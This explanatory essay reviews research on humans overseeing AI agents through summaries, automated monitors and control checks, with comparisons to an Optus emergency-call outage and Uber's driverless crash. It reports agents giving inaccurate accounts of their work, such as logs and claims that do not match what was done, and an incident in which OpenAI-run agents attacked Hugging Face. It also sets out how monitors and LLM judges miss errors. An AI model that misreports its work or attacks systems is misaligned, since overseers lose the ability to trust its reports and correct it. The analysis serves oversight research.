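| Tempe | Uber removed the one-second delay and kept the car manufacturer's own emergency braking switched on | Uber returned to two operators in each car and monitored them in real time |

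Optus's state-by-state figures would have shown this outage, but states are an imperfect way to group calls. Two of the callers who could not get through were in New South Wales, near the border, and their phones were using South Australian towers. Figures for each gateway would group calls that are likely to fail together and would also show a failure too small to affect a whole state.

Of the remedies, the rule on testing during upgrades addresses what happened most directly. After a review of an earlier Optus outage, the government had already arranged end-to-end tests of the emergency system every six months, due to begin in November 2025. Those tests can reveal lasting weaknesses, such as phones that fail to camp on, but a brief test on a random date has about a 0.3% chance of falling within a particular 14-hour outage.

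Optus had shortened a timer for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 after the regulator raised concerns about one model of phone that could not reconnect. Schott found that this setting was the only significant difference between Optus's network and others in how emergency calls behaved, and it appears to have made phones less likely to camp on to another network. Optus has since restored the longer setting. In tests, some phones still took 40 to 60 seconds to reach another network, and James quotes Schott in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* as doubting that people in an emergency would wait that long in silence.

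The Senate committee recommended that customers be able to use any mobile network when their own is unavailable. Labor and Coalition senators did not support making this compulsory now. Switching phones automatically when an emergency call failed could have connected many of the 455 calls, but a system that required the company to declare an outage first would not have helped during the 13 hours when Optus did not know it had one.

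Uber's second operator has a similar limitation. Two people can share the work and discourage each other from using a phone, but flight 401 crashed despite having four people in the cockpit. Adding a person helps most when that person's specific task is to watch and somebody else regularly checks that they do it.

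## Studies of people overseeing AI agents through summaries

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out in many steps, such as searching websites or editing code. One person can run several agents at once, and companies run far more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal research platform. If each agent wrote a 100-word summary of its work every hour, the summaries would total three million words an hour. Reading them at 250 words a minute, without checking anything, would take 200 people.

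At that scale, operators need a filter on what the agents report, and the filter can itself be a language model. Researchers have only recently started testing how well people catch agents' mistakes through summaries.

### Language models as a supervisory layer

An engineer can look up the limit in an ordinary alarm rule. If the limit is 4 bar, the engineer can test the rule at 3.9 and 4.1 and be fairly sure what it will do at 5. A language model told to report "anything important" has no such limit. Engineers can run it on a thousand old logs and count its misses, but it may miss different things if the next log is worded differently.

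Nobody can list in advance what a language model's summary will omit. The model may leave out different things each time, and the summary can read just as smoothly without the missing fact. By contrast, engineers can calculate the blind spots of a display that adds up indicators with fixed weights.

The model may also share blind spots with the agents it reports on. If both misread a web page in the same way, the summary will confirm the mistake. A summariser that reads only an agent's log can't correct errors in it. In one experiment, an agent's log recorded three items in an online shopping cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log.

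Technical tests of such layers look promising. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that thins out and summarises alerts from large cloud services. On one data set, its summaries were right 98.5% of the time about whether an incident needed action, and 90.5% of the time about its cause. Two engineers rated the summaries 4.8 out of 5 for actionability and 4.9 for relevance.

Without the step that retrieves background documents, accuracy about whether action was needed fell to 86.5%. If that step failed silently in use, the layer would still produce summaries, but nine times as many would be wrong about whether to act. The engineers' ratings also fell, to about 3, so an attentive reader might notice the change. But the engineers were scoring the summaries, not relying on them during a shift.

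*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tests a language-model agent that raises alarms about the condition of machines. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, the agent gave one false alarm and one redundant one. The paper calls this 5% false alarm rate significantly better than that of existing systems, but warns that it depends on the set-up. With only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Even if it is 5%, most alarms would be false when faults are rare. With one fault in every 1,000 checks, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

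### A faster display that found no more errors

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's existing display, Magentic-UI, shows its plan, each action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

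In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, but working out the savings from annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the record of actions long and repetitive, and several concentrated on the final result.

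The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, along with the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. Participants used each display on different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly.

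For the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the existing display and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
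| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, with 37 for the new display and 35 for the old one. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display helped them find errors faster but did not help them find more. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that participants had rejected with the old display.

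The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a person who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look again. Green check marks may have contributed to this rise. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

The study had 12 participants, so accuracy could have risen or fallen moderately without being detected, and the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. An operator with 30 agents could not do every task personally. Still, the result resembles that from the Halden nuclear simulator, where crews clearly preferred the most filtered alarms but performed no better with them.

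### Code that passes its tests

Programmers often judge an agent's code by running automatic tests, which reduce hundreds of lines to "pass" or "fail". In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when the tests pass but the code is wrong. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests could not detect. One silent defect made a billing program ignore refunds. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

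Participants readily identified the defects that made the tests fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the silent defect, averaging 4.30 out of 5 in the first round of three tasks, compared with 4.12 when they had not. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the silent defect.

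The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects in other ways. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

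Complacency therefore explains only part of the result, because many people checked the wrong thing. Participants in the older monitoring experiments knew which gauges to look at, but someone checking an agent's code first has to work out what could be wrong with it. This is probably why programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

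Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have been enough to catch it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who was about to miss something, so a company could not yet use sensors that track them to warn an inattentive reviewer.

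After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first, but their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the improvement is also consistent with the older finding that people check an aid more thoroughly once they have seen it fail.

A visible failure may help people catch silent defects, but only briefly, and the evidence for this is weak. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people. Across all tasks, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one.

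The study supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. It also shows that this advice is hard to follow with agents, because their faulty work can look as finished as their good work.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. One developer, for example, kept a list of things the agent must never delete.

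They rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait and check the result. The developers talked most about the final review, where they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
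- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the work was outside their own expertise.

Developers take these shortcuts because reading code they did not write is slow, agents produce a lot of it, and each correction by the agent can change other parts, so the review starts again. But one developer read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system.

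But the experiment with silent defects shows that relying on passing tests can fail badly, and the browser study shows the same for judging work by its plan. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the most troubling, because people then supervise it least where they are least able to notice a mistake. In the experiment, beginners missed five of every six silent defects.

One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. This works if the agents make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases, and even then they may give different wrong answers. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree on a wrong answer in nearly 10% of cases, and the developer would trust the result more when it was barely more likely to be right.

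The interviews show what experienced developers say they do, but not how many faults they miss. The interviews also date from 2025, and developers who now give agents longer tasks may have more reason to watch the agents work.

### Agents between plant alarms and action

Language models can propose actions as well as summarise. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) placed language-model agents between the alarms and the controls of a simulated acetone plant. The plant has 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions that the agents cannot override. When a monitoring program detects a fault, the agents work out the likely cause and propose up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump. In most versions of the system, the commands must pass a separate check before they are carried out.

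The researchers tested 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stop the plant if nobody intervenes. They compared five ways of handling the proposed commands, which in one series of tests with OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model gave these results:

| Check on the agent's commands | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| None, beyond whether the plant can execute them | 9 |
| A second call to the same language model | 11 |
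| A simulation of what the commands would do | 5 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 |
| Fixed rules and a simulation | 6 |

Having the model judge its own proposals did slightly worse than having no check. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times without a check, 15 times with the model as judge and 7 times with fixed rules. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a model and a judge from the same family may make correlated errors. They ran each combination only once, so a difference of two stops could be chance. The advantage of fixed rules over the judge is larger and appears with both models.

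The tests also suggest that showing the operator three diagnoses instead of one would make a summary safer, though it would take a little longer to read. When the monitoring program first confirmed a fault, GPT-5 nano's top diagnosis was a real fault in 15 of the 20 scenarios, while its top three always included one. Showing only the top diagnosis would have misled the operator in the other five scenarios.

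No human operators took part in the 500 runs, and the shift operator who reset the safety functions was simulated. The researchers also stopped the plant's clock while the agents were working, so slow decisions did no harm. In the checks that used simulation, the model matched the plant exactly, which no model of a real plant does. The results show that agents can prevent stops in this simulated plant. They don't show whether an operator would notice a bad command, or would still know how to run the plant after a year of leaving such decisions to agents.

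*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for the control room of a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the initial tests, the assistant would only advise operators. The planned evaluation covers operators' workload and trust as well as the accuracy of the assistant's answers. It should also count the mistakes that operators catch, because the browser study shows that confidence can rise without any improvement in error detection.

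### Do agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than a person can read and often ask for permission to continue. After approving many such requests, people stop reading them closely. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skill they need to judge it.

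Bainbridge had already made much of this argument in 1983, but Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, training may produce more of them, making careful review even less likely. This would be a new risk, because operators' approval doesn't change a fixed alarm rule. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure the full loop, so it remains a hypothesis.

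The evidence that people lose skills is also indirect. Some of it comes from studies of tasks such as essay writing, and the 2026 oversight experiments were too short to measure a decline. Participants in those experiments missed many errors, but without earlier results from the same people, the experiments can't show whether using agents made them worse at catching them.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. They accept that better explanations and logs would help but doubt that these would be enough, because users rarely study every detail, explanations can be wrong, and no display fully prevents the fatigue of approving requests through a long session. They also reject the idea that better-behaved AI will soon make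 human oversight unnecessary, because that would require advances nobody has demonstrated.

A stronger reply is that automated monitors can cover more work than people could read. Suppose 30,000 agents each complete ten tasks a day and one task in 10,000 is harmful, so 30 of the 300,000 daily tasks are harmful. If people review 1,000 random tasks a day and recognise 40% of the harmful ones they see, they will find about one every 25 days.

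Suppose that a monitor reads everything, detects 80% of the harmful tasks and gives false alarms on 0.1% of the others. It will raise about 324 alarms a day, 24 of them real. If the same people review all the alarms and are no better at recognising harm, they will find nine or ten harmful tasks a day. That is about 240 times as many as they would find without the monitor, and they will have less to read.

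The figures are invented, but the advantage is so large that even a much worse monitor would be worth having, so the case for automated monitoring is very strong for fleets of this size. This is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend automated checks alongside human review. In the example, people still dismiss more than half of the real alarms. Only about 7% of all alarms are real, and the older experiments suggest that such a low rate would make people less willing to respond. The monitor also misses six harmful tasks a day, and if it shares the agents' blind spots, these may be the same kinds of task every day.

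Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system is not working also applies to the monitor. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. If the planted errors also had to pass through the monitor, the test would cover the monitor and the person together. It would work best with errors the monitor's designers did not anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that companies could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

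### The Hugging Face incident

An attack in July 2026 shows why it matters whether monitoring reaches people in time. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published that August, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

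The victim therefore knew about the attack at least four days before the company running the agents linked the attack to its agents. Optus also learned from outsiders that emergency calls were failing, but the delay there was hours rather than days.

The dates alone don't explain the delay. If no monitor covered what the agents were doing, the cause was a design oversight. If staff on duty dismissed a clear alert, the cause was inattention. If an alert went to a log or mailbox nobody was watching, the case would be closer to FirstEnergy's, where servers paged the computer staff but the operators were told nothing. A company that wants to shorten such a delay has to know which of these happened, since a more sensitive monitor would not help if the alerts never reached anyone.

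### What researchers have not tested

Faults are far too common in the new experiments, as they were in the older ones. Half of the answers in the last browser study were wrong, and four of the six programming tasks started with defective code. Participants had good reason to be suspicious, and one said they had begun to look for traps. A developer whose agent has been right 200 times in a row may check less. As agents improve, their errors will become rarer, and the experiments on rare failures suggest that this will make each remaining error harder to catch.

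These studies also don't compare language-model summaries with fixed alarm rules for the same operators and faults, so they don't show whether a summary's flexibility makes up for its unpredictable omissions. And they don't test whether the likelihood alarms that helped busy people in older experiments would help someone choose which of 300 agents to inspect.

The largest gap in this research concerns summarisers that fail without an obvious sign. When an ordinary alarm system stops working, a long silence can alert its operators. A language model that receives only half of the agents' logs, or an old copy of them, may still write a fluent report that looks complete. A company could test for this quite cheaply by giving the summariser yesterday's logs one morning and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.
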